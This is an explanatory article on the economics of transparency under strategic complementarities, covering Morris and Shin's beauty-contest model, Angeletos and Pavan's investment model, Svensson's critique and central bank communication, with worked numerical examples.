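# Transparency and coordination in economies with complementarities: when more disclosure of information hurts

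## Investments that depend on each other, and information that everyone shares

Many investments pay better when other people invest too, so each person has reason to invest more when others do. Economists call this complementarity. When people hear a public announcement, they learn something about the world, and they also learn what everyone else has heard, which helps them guess what others will do. Economists who study transparency ask whether a more accurate announcement leaves people better off once they respond to both kinds of information. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built a model in which it can leave them worse off. Angeletos and Pavan (2004), in *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities*, replied that clearer public information usually helps when society gains from coordination, though it can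 do harm when complementarity is strong enough for an economy to get stuck at a low level of investment.

### A factory that needs other factories

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to build an electric bus factory, which would cost 10. The factory will earn 16 if parts makers set up nearby and bus operators install chargers, and 6 if they do not. The parts makers and operators face the same costs and earnings, because their plants and chargers are worth little without buses.

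Fundamentals are facts that affect payoffs whatever anyone decides, such as how well the production process works and how many people ride buses. If the fundamentals were so good that the factory would earn 11 by itself, the firm would build regardless of what the others did. Here the fundamentals are middling, so the decision depends on what the firm expects the others to do.

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which each person does the best they can, given what everyone else is doing. The bus case has two equilibria. If everyone builds, each firm gains 6 and would lose that by pulling out. If nobody builds, each gets nothing, and a firm that built alone would lose 4. The second equilibrium is a coordination failure because everyone is worse off than in the first, yet nobody gains by departing from it alone. Welfare, the average payoff of everyone involved, is 6 in the first equilibrium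 and 0 in the second, although the fundamentals and the information are the same in both.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, used this idea to connect several seemingly unrelated theories of unemployment. They distinguish complementarity, in which one person's action affects what others choose to do, from spillovers, in which it affects how well off others are. A neighbour's new road may make a firm richer without changing how much the firm wants to build, which is a spillover without complementarity. Coordination failure needs both, because complementarity makes several equilibria possible and spillovers make some of them better than others. Their starkest example, taken from the economist John Bryant, is a production process whose output depends on the smallest contribution. Nobody wants to work harder than the group's least hard-working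 member, so any effort level up to some ceiling is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it.

Much of the theory replaces the yes-or-no decision with a choice of how much to invest. In Angeletos and Pavan's version, each unit of investment returns (1 − a) times the fundamentals plus a times the average investment of everybody, and investing an amount k costs k²/2. One more unit then costs k, so a firm keeps investing until k equals the return it expects:

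best investment = (1 − a) × expected fundamentals + a × expected average investment

The coordination weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a person's best action follows the average action. With a = 0.5, a firm that expects fundamentals of 10 and average investment of 6 will invest 8. Morris and Shin's model has different payoffs but leads to the same rule.

Complementarity also magnifies shocks. Suppose a shock makes every firm want to invest one more unit, holding the others' investment fixed. With a = 0.5, each firm then adds another half unit because the others have added one, then a quarter, and so on. Each firm's investment rises by a total of 1/(1 − a) = 2 units.

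Cooper and John show that complementarities can produce several equilibria only if the best action rises, at some point, at least one for one with the actions of others. When a is below 1 this never happens, so the smooth model has a single equilibrium. It does happen in the bus case, because a firm goes from building nothing to building a whole factory once it expects the others to build. Even a single equilibrium can be a poor one when one person's investment benefits others. Each investor ignores that benefit, and Cooper and John find that everyone would gain if all invested somewhat more.

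### Public and private signals

Firms seldom know the fundamentals exactly. Instead, they have signals, which are noisy pieces of information about the fundamentals. A public signal, such as an official forecast of demand for buses, is seen by every firm, and every firm knows that the others see it. A private signal, such as the results of a firm's own talks with customers, is seen by only that firm. Private signals need not come from secret sources. Angeletos and Pavan point out that firms may read the same official statistics differently, which has the same effect as having separate sources.

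In the standard model, each signal equals the true value plus a normally distributed random error. All firms share the error in the public signal, so it pushes their actions in the same direction and moves the average action, which is called volatility. The errors in private signals differ from firm to firm and push their actions apart, which produces dispersion.

The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance (the average squared size) of its error, so a higher number means a more accurate signal. Let P be the precision of the public signal and Q the precision of each private one. A firm with no other information makes its best estimate by giving each signal its share of the total precision:

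estimate = (P × public signal + Q × private signal) / (P + Q)

With P = 1 and Q = 3, the public signal gets a quarter of the weight. If the official forecast is 8 and the firm's own research points to 12, the firm's estimate is 11. The public signal is less precise than the private one, but using it still makes the estimate more accurate. The two precisions add up to 4, so the estimate has an error variance of 1/4, compared with 1/3 for the private signal alone.

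The firm must also predict what the other firms will do, and the public forecast is more useful for this than its accuracy alone would suggest. The firm knows exactly which forecast the others have seen, but not their private signals. In a large population the errors in the private signals cancel out, so those signals average to the true value, which the firm estimates to be 11. Every firm gives the forecast a quarter of the weight. The firm therefore expects the average estimate to be a quarter of 8 plus three quarters of 11, or 10.25, which is lower than its own estimate.

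The firm knows that the others are forming estimates in the same way, so it can also work out what they believe, on average, the average estimate to be. The same arithmetic gives about 9.7, and each further step closes a quarter of the remaining gap to the public signal of 8. Morris and Shin prove that, in general, beliefs about beliefs move closer to the public signal as the chain gets longer, and that private information drops out altogether in the limit. Such chains matter to a firm whose best investment depends on what others invest, because their investment depends in turn on what they expect of everyone else.

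All this requires the forecast to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose the ministry had instead sent each firm the same forecast in a sealed letter, without mentioning the other letters. Each firm would have learned just as much about demand, but very little about what its suppliers had read. As a commercial example, Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's finding that advertisers pay more per viewer to reach a large audience, and that the goods they advertise this way more often have a prominent social side. Common knowledge can even coordinate people around a public event that has no bearing on the fundamentals. In the "sunspot" models of the early 1980s, people respond to such an event simply because they expect others to.

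### Why more information can hurt

Better information cannot hurt a person who decides alone. The statistician David Blackwell gave the classic statement of this result in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), where an "experiment" is any procedure that yields an observation. He calls one experiment more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, a person could use the first to achieve any results they could achieve with the second. He proved that this holds whenever someone could reproduce the second observation by adding random noise to the first, because a person with the first observation can always add the noise, or ignore the observation, and do what they would have done before.

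When several people are involved, ignoring information may no longer protect someone from being harmed by it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, illustrate this with two manufacturers of the same good. For a numerical example, suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose one of them sees the other's output before choosing her own. Her rival knows that she will see it, and makes 6. Her best reply is 3, the price falls to 3, and she earns 9. She would like to ignore what she saw and make 4 as before, but her rival knows that once the 6 units exist, making 4 would earn her only 8. This example has no complementarity, since each firm's best output falls when the other's rises, so information can also do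 harm where there is no coordination problem.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, replies that examples of this kind compare two different games, one in which the player is informed and one in which she is not, and that the other players' behaviour changes along with her information. He places both situations inside one larger game and shows that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if only her own information improves. This seems right, and it means the harm comes from how other players respond to her being informed, so a manufacturer who watched her rival in secret would lose nothing. But the result does not apply to public announcements, which by definition change what everyone knows about everyone else.

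Theory alone gives no general answer to how often information hurts, because the effect depends on the details of the payoffs. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) collects examples in which information helps everyone, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the player who does not, or harms both. Some of the harmful cases are coordination games, where one would expect public information to be most useful. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) later described a broad class of games in which everyone benefits from more information, with Blackwell's single decision-maker as a special case.

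An older argument against disclosure is that it can destroy insurance. Suppose one farmer's land yields 100 sacks of corn in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while another's does the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Before they know the weather, they can agree to split whatever grows, so each is sure of 50 sacks. If a perfect forecast comes out before they have made the deal, the farmer who will have 100 sacks has no reason to share them. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or nothing. The average is still 50, but anyone who dislikes risk is worse off. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that such a community would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until trading was over. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect.

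Nobody in this example is trying to match anybody else's action, and the forecast contains no error. The news does harm only if it arrives before the farmers have signed their agreement. Hirshleifer also noted that news becomes useful when people can still change what they produce. In his example, each person can give up one unit of corn today for either an investment that yields 25 units in a year of plenty or one that yields 24 in a year of scarcity. Without news, everyone prepares for scarcity because corn will be expensive then. News that plenty is coming lets them all switch to the investment that will yield something, but this gain has to be weighed against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a similar trade-off in an economy and finds conditions under which free and precise public information still does more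 harm than good.

### Three meanings of transparency

"Transparency" has several meanings, and a result about one may not hold for the others. In the models of Morris and Shin and of Angeletos and Pavan, it means the accuracy of public information about fundamentals, such as the official forecast of bus demand. Angeletos and Pavan also consider a variant in which the total amount of information stays the same but more of it is common to all firms, so they disagree less. Here, transparency means the precision of public information, P, unless stated otherwise.

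Transparency can also mean that rivals see each other's capabilities. A bus maker may learn that a competitor's battery is two years ahead of its own, or two years behind, and change its plans even if its view of demand stays the same. Visibility of actions, by contrast, means seeing what a rival has done, such as pouring the foundations of a plant or, in the example of the two manufacturers, making 6 units. Both manufacturers knew the fundamentals perfectly from the start, yet one still lost by seeing the other's move. The distinction matters in practice because a government could publish an excellent demand forecast while every firm kept its engineering and its building plans secret.

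### The debate over central banks

The question became prominent because of central banks, most of which said little in the 1980s. Bracke recalls in *Central Bank Communication in the Past Two Decades* that researchers at the time asked how much secrecy was best, though most of them wanted more openness. The United States Federal Reserve issued its first statement after a policy meeting on 4 February 1994. Rugaber (2026) recounts in *Warsh's gamble* that the statement announced the first rise in the Fed's key interest rate in five years, and that the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4% that day.

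The case for openness was that a central bank controls only very short-term interest rates. Share prices, exchange rates and long-term borrowing costs depend on what markets expect the bank to do next, so it has more influence over them if it explains itself. Morris and Shin wrote the first version of their paper for a conference on monetary policy transparency in Frankfurt in October 2000. They saw a danger in this influence, because any mistakes in what a bank says can also coordinate expectations. They pointed out that Australia had moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because of a feeling that noise in the monthly ones was unsettling markets.

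Research since then has mostly favoured openness, without settling how much or what kind. In their survey *Central Bank Communication and Monetary Policy*, Blinder and several colleagues found good evidence that communication moves markets and makes policy easier to predict, but no agreement on the best strategy. They added in a VoxEU column that a central bank should perhaps be wary of speaking about matters on which its information is noisy.

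The argument has resumed under Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026. He thinks markets have come to depend too much on the Fed's guidance, and he has sharply shortened the post-meeting statement and removed its hints about future interest rates. Some analysts told Rugaber to expect bigger swings in share and bond prices. By November, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), Warsh was also reducing how often the Fed votes on interest rates, and former insiders were worried about the consequences.

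Morris and Shin's argument gives only limited support to this change. They accepted that central bankers know their own intentions very well, and that announcing those intentions should therefore bring beliefs closer to the truth. They were concerned about subjects such as the proper level of share prices, where a central banker may know no more than anyone else but will still have a disproportionate effect. Guidance about the next interest-rate decision is mostly a statement of intentions, but it also rests on an economic forecast that can be wrong.

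## Guessing what others will do: how a public signal gets too much weight

Morris and Shin's warning about central banks comes from a model of people who want to get the right answer and also want their answers to be close to everyone else's. They took the idea from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the most popular ones. A reader who wants to win will pick the faces she expects other readers to pick rather than those she likes best, and the other readers are doing the same. Economists call games like this beauty contests.

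### A prize for being near the crowd

In Morris and Shin's version, each person chooses a number, which might be a price or an amount to invest. Each person's payoff is minus a loss, and the loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − a) × (own action − fundamentals)² + a × (own distance − average distance)

The first part of the loss is a penalty for being wrong about the world. The second part is a contest over distance, which is the average squared gap between a person's action and everyone else's. She gains if her distance is below the population average and loses if it is above.

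In this contest, one person's gains are other people's losses. Suppose there are only three people, who choose 8, 10 and 12. Each person's distance is her average squared gap from all three choices, including her own. The distance is 2.67 for the person at 10 and 6.67 for each of the others, so the average is 5.33. The person at 10 gains 2.67 and the others lose 1.33 each, which adds up to zero. If all three had chosen 10, nobody would have gained or lost anything. Staying close together therefore does nothing for the group as a whole, even though each person wants to do it. For this reason, Morris and Shin measure welfare by the first part of the payoff alone, divided by the constant 1 − a. The loss to society is then the average squared gap between people's actions and the fundamentals.

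Each person still cares about both parts, so she minimises her own loss by following the same rule as in the investment example and choosing (1 − a) × expected fundamentals + a × expected average action. If everyone knew the fundamentals, everyone would choose them and there would be no loss. If people had only a public signal, they would all choose that, and the loss would be 1/P, so a more accurate signal would always help. In this model, public information can do harm only when people also have private information that it might lead them to neglect.

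### The weight on the public signal

Suppose everyone gives the public signal a weight w and their own private signal the remaining 1 − w. Since private errors cancel out, the average action is w × public signal + (1 − w) × fundamentals. Each person knows the public signal and has an estimate of the fundamentals, so she can predict this average. Putting her prediction into the rule gives

best action = aw × public signal + (1 − aw) × estimate of the fundamentals

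Her estimate gives the private signal a share of Q/(P + Q). In her action, the private signal therefore has a weight of (1 − aw) × Q/(P + Q). In equilibrium this must equal 1 − w, because she is behaving like everyone else. Solving for w gives

w = P / (P + (1 − a)Q)

Someone who cared only about the fundamentals would give the public signal a weight of P/(P + Q). Wanting to match others therefore makes people behave as they would if everyone's private signal were less precise, with precision (1 − a)Q instead of Q.

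With P = 1 and Q = 3, the bus firm gave the official forecast of 8 a quarter of the weight and its own research figure of 12 the rest, so it estimated the fundamentals at 11. If a = 0.5, the forecast gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4 in the firm's action, which is 10.4. The chain of beliefs about beliefs gives the same figure. Half of the action rests on the firm's own estimate of 11, a quarter on its guess of 10.25 for the average estimate, an eighth on the next step of about 9.7, and so on. Raising a shifts weight to the later steps, which are closer to the public signal.

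Nobody is making a mistake here, although Morris and Shin describe the behaviour as overreaction. Woodford (2005), in *Central Bank Communication and Policy Effectiveness*, points out that each person gives the public signal the weight that minimises her own expected loss, and that she could ignore it if it harmed her. Giving the public signal more weight brings a person's action closer to what others do, and she gains at their expense. When everyone does this, the gains and losses cancel, and people's actions are less accurate than their information would have allowed.

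### When a more accurate signal makes things worse

A person's error is w times the public error plus (1 − w) times her private error, so its average square is

w²/P + (1 − w)²/Q

The first term is volatility and the second is dispersion. Substituting the equilibrium weight gives the loss:

loss = (P + (1 − a)²Q) / (P + (1 − a)Q)²

More precise private signals always reduce this. A more precise public signal has a smaller error, but people also give that error more weight. Differentiating with respect to P shows which effect is larger:

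change in loss per unit of P = ((2a − 1)(1 − a)Q − P) / (P + (1 − a)Q)³

The denominator is positive, so greater precision raises the loss whenever P/Q is below (2a − 1)(1 − a). When a is one half or less, that expression is zero or negative, so greater precision cannot raise the loss.

The table below gives the figures for a = 3/4 and Q = 1. Its last column shows the loss if people weighted each signal only by its accuracy.

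| Public precision P | Weight on public signal | Weight justified by accuracy | Volatility | Dispersion | Loss | Loss with justified weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

At P = 1/8 the public signal is very poor, with an error variance of 8 against 1 for a private signal, yet people give it a third of the weight. They disagree less than they would without it, but they share a large error, and the loss is a third higher than with no public signal. The loss falls as P rises. It returns to 1, its level without a public signal, at P = 1/2, and drops to 0.68 when the public signal is as precise as a private one.

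The break-even point is P = 1/2 because people there give the public signal exactly twice the weight that its accuracy justifies. For given signals, the loss is a quadratic function of the weight w and is lowest at w = P/(P + Q), so giving the signal twice that weight is exactly as bad as giving it none. Publishing is therefore worse than silence if people more than double the justified weight, which happens when P is below (2a − 1)Q. This requires a to be above one half, because people exaggerate the weight of a very imprecise signal by a factor of nearly 1/(1 − a), which can exceed 2 only for such values of a.

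Because the loss first rises and then falls as precision increases, intermediate precision can be the worst choice. Morris and Shin note that an authority able to choose any precision up to some limit should either choose the limit or publish nothing, and that publishing nothing will often be best if precision is expensive. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) observes that an authority able to reveal the fundamentals exactly should do so, because the loss would then be zero. Woodford cautions that a central bank that "says less" in this model releases an estimate with more random noise, which few people who advise central banks to be discreet have in mind.

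The case for silence is stronger if only the average action matters, as it might to a central bank trying to steer the whole economy. Dispersion then does no harm, because private errors cancel out, so only the volatility column of the table would count. Publishing nothing would be better than publishing any imperfect forecast. Morris and Shin discuss a version of this case with a finite number of people, but they call it rather simplistic. Real private signals draw on some of the same information, so their errors would not all cancel.

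### How bad would the forecast have to be?

Svensson (2006), in a comment subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, accepted the model but argued that economists had drawn the wrong lesson from it. The expression (2a − 1)(1 − a) is largest when a = 3/4, where it equals 1/8. Making the public signal more precise can therefore do harm only if it is less than one eighth as precise as each person's private signal. At other values of a, it must be even less precise. If a is 5/8 or 7/8, for instance, the public signal's error variance must be more than ten times that of a private signal.

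Svensson also compared publishing with not publishing. The hurdle (2a − 1)Q is always below Q, because a is below 1, so a public signal as precise as a private one always beats no public signal. He considered even this comparison too favorable to not publishing, since newspapers, government statistics and private forecasts would still provide public information if the central bank published nothing. This information can lower the hurdle considerably. In the example with a = 3/4 and Q = 1, suppose people already have public information with a precision of 1/16. The loss is then 1.28 before the central bank publishes anything, and it falls below that once total public precision passes 0.22. The hurdle is 0.5 when people start with no public information.

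Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that central banks could be that badly informed, given how much they spend on collecting and analysing data. He cited *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000), which compared inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff with commercial ones. The Fed kept its staff forecasts secret for five years, so commercial forecasters could not copy them. Using Fed forecasts from 1991 and earlier, Romer and Romer found that when the two disagreed, actual inflation differed from the commercial forecast, on average, by about as much as the Fed's forecast did. Someone who had both forecasts would have done best to give the commercial one almost no weight.

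That advantage has not lasted. According to *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, the Fed was better only at forecasting inflation between 1992 and 2001, and only over very short horizons. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed’s forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 staff forecasts from 1980 to 2019 with the consensus of private forecasters in the same months. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the Fed and 1.58 for the private consensus, and the private forecasts were generally more accurate from the early 2000s on.

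Svensson's argument still holds, because it requires only that the public forecast be at least one eighth as precise as the private one. But the comparison makes the two forecasts look more alike than they are, since both miss shocks that nobody could have foreseen. Chudik and Martínez García also report that a simple average of the two forecasts had an error of 1.54, which allows a rough correction. If each forecaster's own mistakes are unrelated to the other's, the three figures imply that unforeseeable shocks account for about 1.48 of the error, leaving about 0.16 for the Fed and 0.11 for the private consensus. The Fed's forecast would then be about two thirds as precise as the private one, which is still more than five times the ratio at which harm becomes possible.

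The private forecasts in these studies are also a demanding standard. A consensus forecast combines many professionals' views and is available to every subscriber, so it is hardly a private signal in Morris and Shin's sense. A single firm's information about national inflation, drawn from its own customers, is presumably much less accurate. Woodford considers the required gap in accuracy least plausible when a central bank talks about its own future decisions, because it can predict these better than outsiders even before it has made them.

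### The reply, and how much of the argument is left

Morris and Shin accepted these conclusions in a reply written with Hui Tong (Morris, Shin and Tong 2006). They observed that for an authority deciding whether to publish at all, the hurdle matters more than the one-eighth bound, and that the hurdle approaches Q as a approaches 1. They called the remaining issues empirical. They also gave an example in which public and private signals share an error, and a more precise announcement can do harm even at a = 0.5.

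Their point about the hurdle is stronger than it first appears. With a = 0.95 and Q = 1, more precision raises the loss only while P is below 0.045, but over that range the loss rises from 1 to more than 5, and it does not return to 1 until P reaches 0.9. A public signal half as precise as a private one is four times as precise as Svensson's bound requires, yet publishing it where there was no public signal before would raise the loss from 1 to 1.66. The one-eighth bound is therefore a good guide to whether an authority should improve information that people already share, but not to whether it should start publishing on a new subject.

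But the same numbers also strengthen Svensson's remark about existing information. If people already share public information with a precision of just 0.045, every further improvement helps. The hurdle matters only on subjects where people have a good deal of private information and almost no shared information. That might be true of a new kind of asset, or of a technology about which firms keep their findings to themselves, but it is not true of inflation in a rich country.

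The size of a is also unclear. Morris and Shin quote the economist Paul Krugman's suggestion in 2001 that firms had begun to make investment decisions with the "hair-trigger behavior" of financial investors, which would mean that a was rising. Woodford doubts that even financial traders want to match each other in the required way. A trader who has already formed a view of what a bond is worth may decide, on learning that others are eager to buy it, that it is overpriced and he should sell. People who want to differ from the crowd give public information too little weight, which is the opposite of the problem in the beauty contest.

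The authority may even influence a, the weight on coordination. For a related model of firms setting prices, Svensson (2003) showed in *Comment on Jeffrey D. Amato and Hyun Song Shin* that this weight depends on the central bank's policy rule. Each firm wants to follow the average price more closely when the bank's target depends more on output relative to prices, and wants to move away from the average price when the weight on output is low enough. Svensson also doubted that firms reason through many layers of beliefs about others' beliefs. If people reason only as far as subjects in experiments do, public information always helps in Morris and Shin's model, according to *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*.

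Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that coordination has no value to society. Woodford finds that a more precise public signal always reduces the average loss if that loss also includes the cost of people failing to match each other. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) finds that differences in people's positions in a network can reverse the effect of information on welfare, so using a single value of *a* for the whole population may be misleading.

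People still overweight the public signal even if Svensson's objection is right. Whenever a is above zero and people have both kinds of signal, they give the public one more weight than its accuracy justifies, and some of the benefit of publishing is lost. In the table, a public signal as precise as a private one could have cut the loss from 1 to 0.5, but cuts it only to 0.68. This is a reason to take care that public information is accurate, but usually not a reason to withhold it. Gao (2007) finds a similar pattern in stock markets in *Keynesian Beauty Contest, Accounting Disclosure, and Market Efficiency*. Prices there give too much weight to public information, but more of it still always brings them closer to the fundamental value.

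An announcement can be worth making on average and still do damage on a particular occasion. Morris and Shin mention a belief that flawed British earnings statistics led to unjustifiably tight credit in the spring and summer of 1998. Even if that is right, it does not show that Britain would have been better off without the statistics, because the loss in the model is an average over all possible errors, including small ones.

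### Acting on information without publishing it

James and Lawler (2011), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, revived the case for secrecy by adding a policy tool that Morris and Shin had left out. Central banks can change interest rates as well as make announcements, so James and Lawler let the authority use its information to offset part of a shock directly. They found that publishing the information then lowers welfare for every value of a between 0 and 1, however accurate the authority's signal is, short of perfection.

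The policy works because the authority responds to its own signal while each person responds to hers, and people have no announcement to give too much weight to. James and Lawler calculate that, if it publishes nothing, the authority should offset only a fraction P/(P + Q) of the shock it thinks it has detected, where P is now the precision of its secret signal. If it tried to offset the whole shock, people would expect nothing left to respond to and would stop using their own information. With the right fraction, the combined response gives each signal the weight its accuracy justifies. For P = Q = 1 and a = 3/4, the loss falls to 0.5, from 0.68 when the authority publishes its signal and does nothing else.

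This requires an authority whose actions can fully replace those of the public. People must also know the rule it follows and choose their own actions before they see what it has done. The last condition is hard to meet with interest rates, because markets watch them closely. Romer and Romer found that when the Fed raised its target rate by one percentage point, commercial forecasters raised their inflation forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 points, apparently because they thought the increase reflected what the Fed knew. A central bank that acts on a secret forecast is therefore likely to reveal part of it.

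## When investment benefits others: why clearer public information usually helps

In Morris and Shin's contest, a person who gets closer to the crowd gains only what others lose, whereas an electric bus factory and nearby parts makers benefit each other. Angeletos and Pavan modelled investments of this second kind and found that when complementarity is weak, a more accurate public signal always raises welfare, even if it makes total investment less stable.

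### The same behaviour at a different cost

The payoffs are those of the smooth investment model described at the start, and Angeletos and Pavan assume that a is below 1/2. Firms follow the same rule as people in the beauty contest, so they give the public signal the same weight and produce the same volatility and dispersion. The two games differ in how much errors reduce welfare, but someone who saw only the players' choices could not tell which game they were playing.

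Suppose the fundamentals are 10 and a = 0.4. If every firm invests 10, each unit returns 10 and each firm earns 10 × 10 − 10²/2 = 50. Now suppose a misleading forecast makes all firms invest 12 or all invest 8, with equal chances. At 12, each unit returns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8 and each firm earns 57.6. At 8, each unit returns 9.2 and each firm earns 41.6. The average is 49.6, so the shared error lowers average earnings by 0.4. If instead half the firms invest 12 and the other half invest 8, each unit returns 10 and every firm earns 48. Errors of the same size then lower average earnings by 2, five times as much.

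Shared errors do less harm because firms that overinvest together raise the return on each other's investment. They invest most when returns are high and least when returns are low, which offsets part of the loss. A firm that overinvests while another underinvests doesn't get this benefit.

In general, the average payoff is half the square of the fundamentals minus half of a loss, where

loss = (1 − 2a) × volatility + dispersion = ((1 − 2a)P + (1 − a)²Q) / (P + (1 − a)Q)²

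The beauty contest has the same loss, except that volatility gets full weight. When a = 0.4, volatility gets a fifth of that weight in the investment game. The table compares the two games for a = 0.4 and Q = 1.

| Public precision P | Volatility | Dispersion | Loss, investment model | Loss, beauty contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
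| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

When P rises from 0.25 to 0.5, volatility rises from 0.35 to 0.41, because firms rely more on a signal whose errors they share. The loss still falls from 0.57 to 0.38, because firms disagree much less. Volatility keeps rising until P reaches (1 − a)Q, which is 0.6 in this example. A government that judged its statistics by how steady investment was could therefore wrongly conclude that better statistics had done harm.

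Differentiating the loss shows that this holds generally:

change in loss per unit of P = −((1 − 2a)P + (1 − a)Q) / (P + (1 − a)Q)³

This is negative whenever a is below 1/2. The beauty contest's loss also falls at every such a, as the last column of the table illustrates. So far, a better public signal helps in both models, though by different amounts.

The two models give different results when people share more of the information they already have. Suppose the total precision P + Q stays at 1, so that each firm's estimate of the fundamentals remains equally accurate. If all the information is private, the loss is 1 in both models. Making half of it public raises the loss to 1.06 in the beauty contest, because people give the shared half too much weight. In the investment model, the same change cuts the loss to 0.44, and making all of the information public cuts it to 0.2. A ministry could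 make information more public in this sense by explaining its figures so clearly that all firms read them the same way, even if the figures were no more accurate.

Angeletos and Pavan also show how to turn one game into the other. If every firm bears an extra cost that cancels the group's benefit from complementarity, firms behave as before, but the loss becomes the same as in the beauty contest. The disagreement is therefore about where the complementarity comes from. Angeletos and Pavan think coordination is probably valuable to society where firms learn from each other's technology, create demand for each other's products or join the same network. The beauty contest is the better model if a trader gains by guessing what other traders will do and those traders lose the same amount.

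### Can better private information do harm?

The investment model also seems to reverse Morris and Shin's finding that more precise private information always helps. Better private signals make each firm's estimate more accurate, but firms then rely more on information that others cannot see, which makes their investment harder to predict. Angeletos and Pavan find that the loss rises with Q if a is above 1/3 and Q is below (3a − 1)P/(1 − a)². With a = 0.4 and P = 1, that threshold is 0.56, and raising Q from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the loss slightly, from 0.219 to 0.225.

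Each firm would still want the better signal for itself, because the signal can only improve its own decisions, but it would prefer that other firms not have better signals. Angeletos and Pavan conclude that firms may collect too much private information, and that a government might help by discouraging this.

When a is above 1/2, the weight on volatility in their formula, 1 − 2a, becomes negative, so shared errors raise the average payoff. With a = 0.75 and fundamentals of 10, firms earn 50 each if they all invest 10, 66 if they all invest 12 and 36 if they all invest 8. An even gamble between 12 and 8 yields 51 on average, more than the 50 from investing exactly the right amount. A noisy public signal can then help by acting as a lottery. In the formula, extra public precision raises the loss once P exceeds (1 − a)Q/(2a − 1), which is half of Q here. Angeletos and Pavan left such values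 of a out of their main analysis because they wanted to study economies that are worse off when investment is volatile.

Both results depend on a simplification. Angeletos and Pavan calculated welfare at a given value of the fundamentals, and assumed that firms start with no idea what value to expect. In practice, firms usually have some prior expectation and rely on it more when their signals are poor. They then invest too little when the fundamentals are unusually good and too much when they are unusually bad. These errors lower welfare because one firm's investment benefits the others most when the fundamentals are good. Better information of either kind reduces the errors. Angeletos and Pavan acknowledge in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (2006) that their earlier calculation omitted this effect.

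Including it changes the loss to (P + (1 − a²)Q)/(P + (1 − a)Q)², where P now also includes what everyone knew at the start. With a = 0.4 and P = 1, raising Q from 0.25 to 0.5 now lowers the loss from 0.91 to 0.84. Hellwig (2005), in *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures*, reaches the same conclusion in a different way. Private information does harm only in a version of the model where firms would not collectively underinvest if they knew the fundamentals.

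*Characterizing Social Value of Information* (Ui and Yoshizawa, 2013) analyses a large family of games that includes this one. Its results imply that public and private information always help in the investment model, at every a from 0 up to 1. This strengthens the case for publishing, because public information helps even when a is above 1/2, where it can do harm in the beauty contest. It also removes the case for discouraging private research, at least in this model.

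### How much people should coordinate

Angeletos and Pavan went on to look for a general test. They imagine a planner who can tell people how to use their information but cannot pass information from one person to another. The planner wants the highest average payoff, and has to choose how much weight everyone should give the public signal. More weight means more volatility and less dispersion, so the best choice depends on how much a shared error costs compared with separate errors of the same size. If c is that relative cost, the best weight is

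efficient weight on public signal = P / (P + cQ)

People choose this weight on their own if their coordination weight is 1 − c. Angeletos and Pavan call 1 − c the socially optimal degree of coordination and compare it with the actual degree, a.

In the beauty contest, shared and separate errors harm society equally, so c is 1 and the efficient degree of coordination is zero. In the investment model, c is 1 − 2a, so the efficient degree is 2a, twice the actual one. With a = 0.4 and P = Q = 1, accuracy alone would justify a weight of 0.5 on the public signal. Firms give it 0.63, but the planner would want 0.83. In this case, firms give public information more weight than its accuracy justifies, as Morris and Shin warned, but still less than is efficient.

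In some other games, people coordinate exactly as much as they should. In Angeletos and Pavan's example, each member of a group loses something by being far from the fundamentals and something by being far from the average action, and nobody gains from anyone else's distance. Here c is 1 − a. Any extra information helps the group, as it helps Blackwell's single decision-maker, because people already do what the planner would tell them to.

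Coordination is only half of the test, because people may also choose inefficiently when they know all the facts. In the investment model, they invest too little. With fundamentals of 10 and a = 0.4, each firm earns 50 when all invest 10, but would earn 90 if all invested 30. No firm has a reason to invest 30 alone. A subsidy of a × average investment on each unit, funded by an equal charge on every firm, would lead them all to invest 30. It would also raise the coordination weight to 2a, so firms would rely on each signal to the efficient degree.

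Without a subsidy, accurate information still helps, because the shortfall is proportional to the fundamentals and investment moves in the right direction. Angeletos and Pavan prove that more precise public information always raises welfare under two conditions. First, actions are complements and people coordinate no more than they should. Second, the gap between what informed people do and what would be best stays the same or widens as their actions rise.

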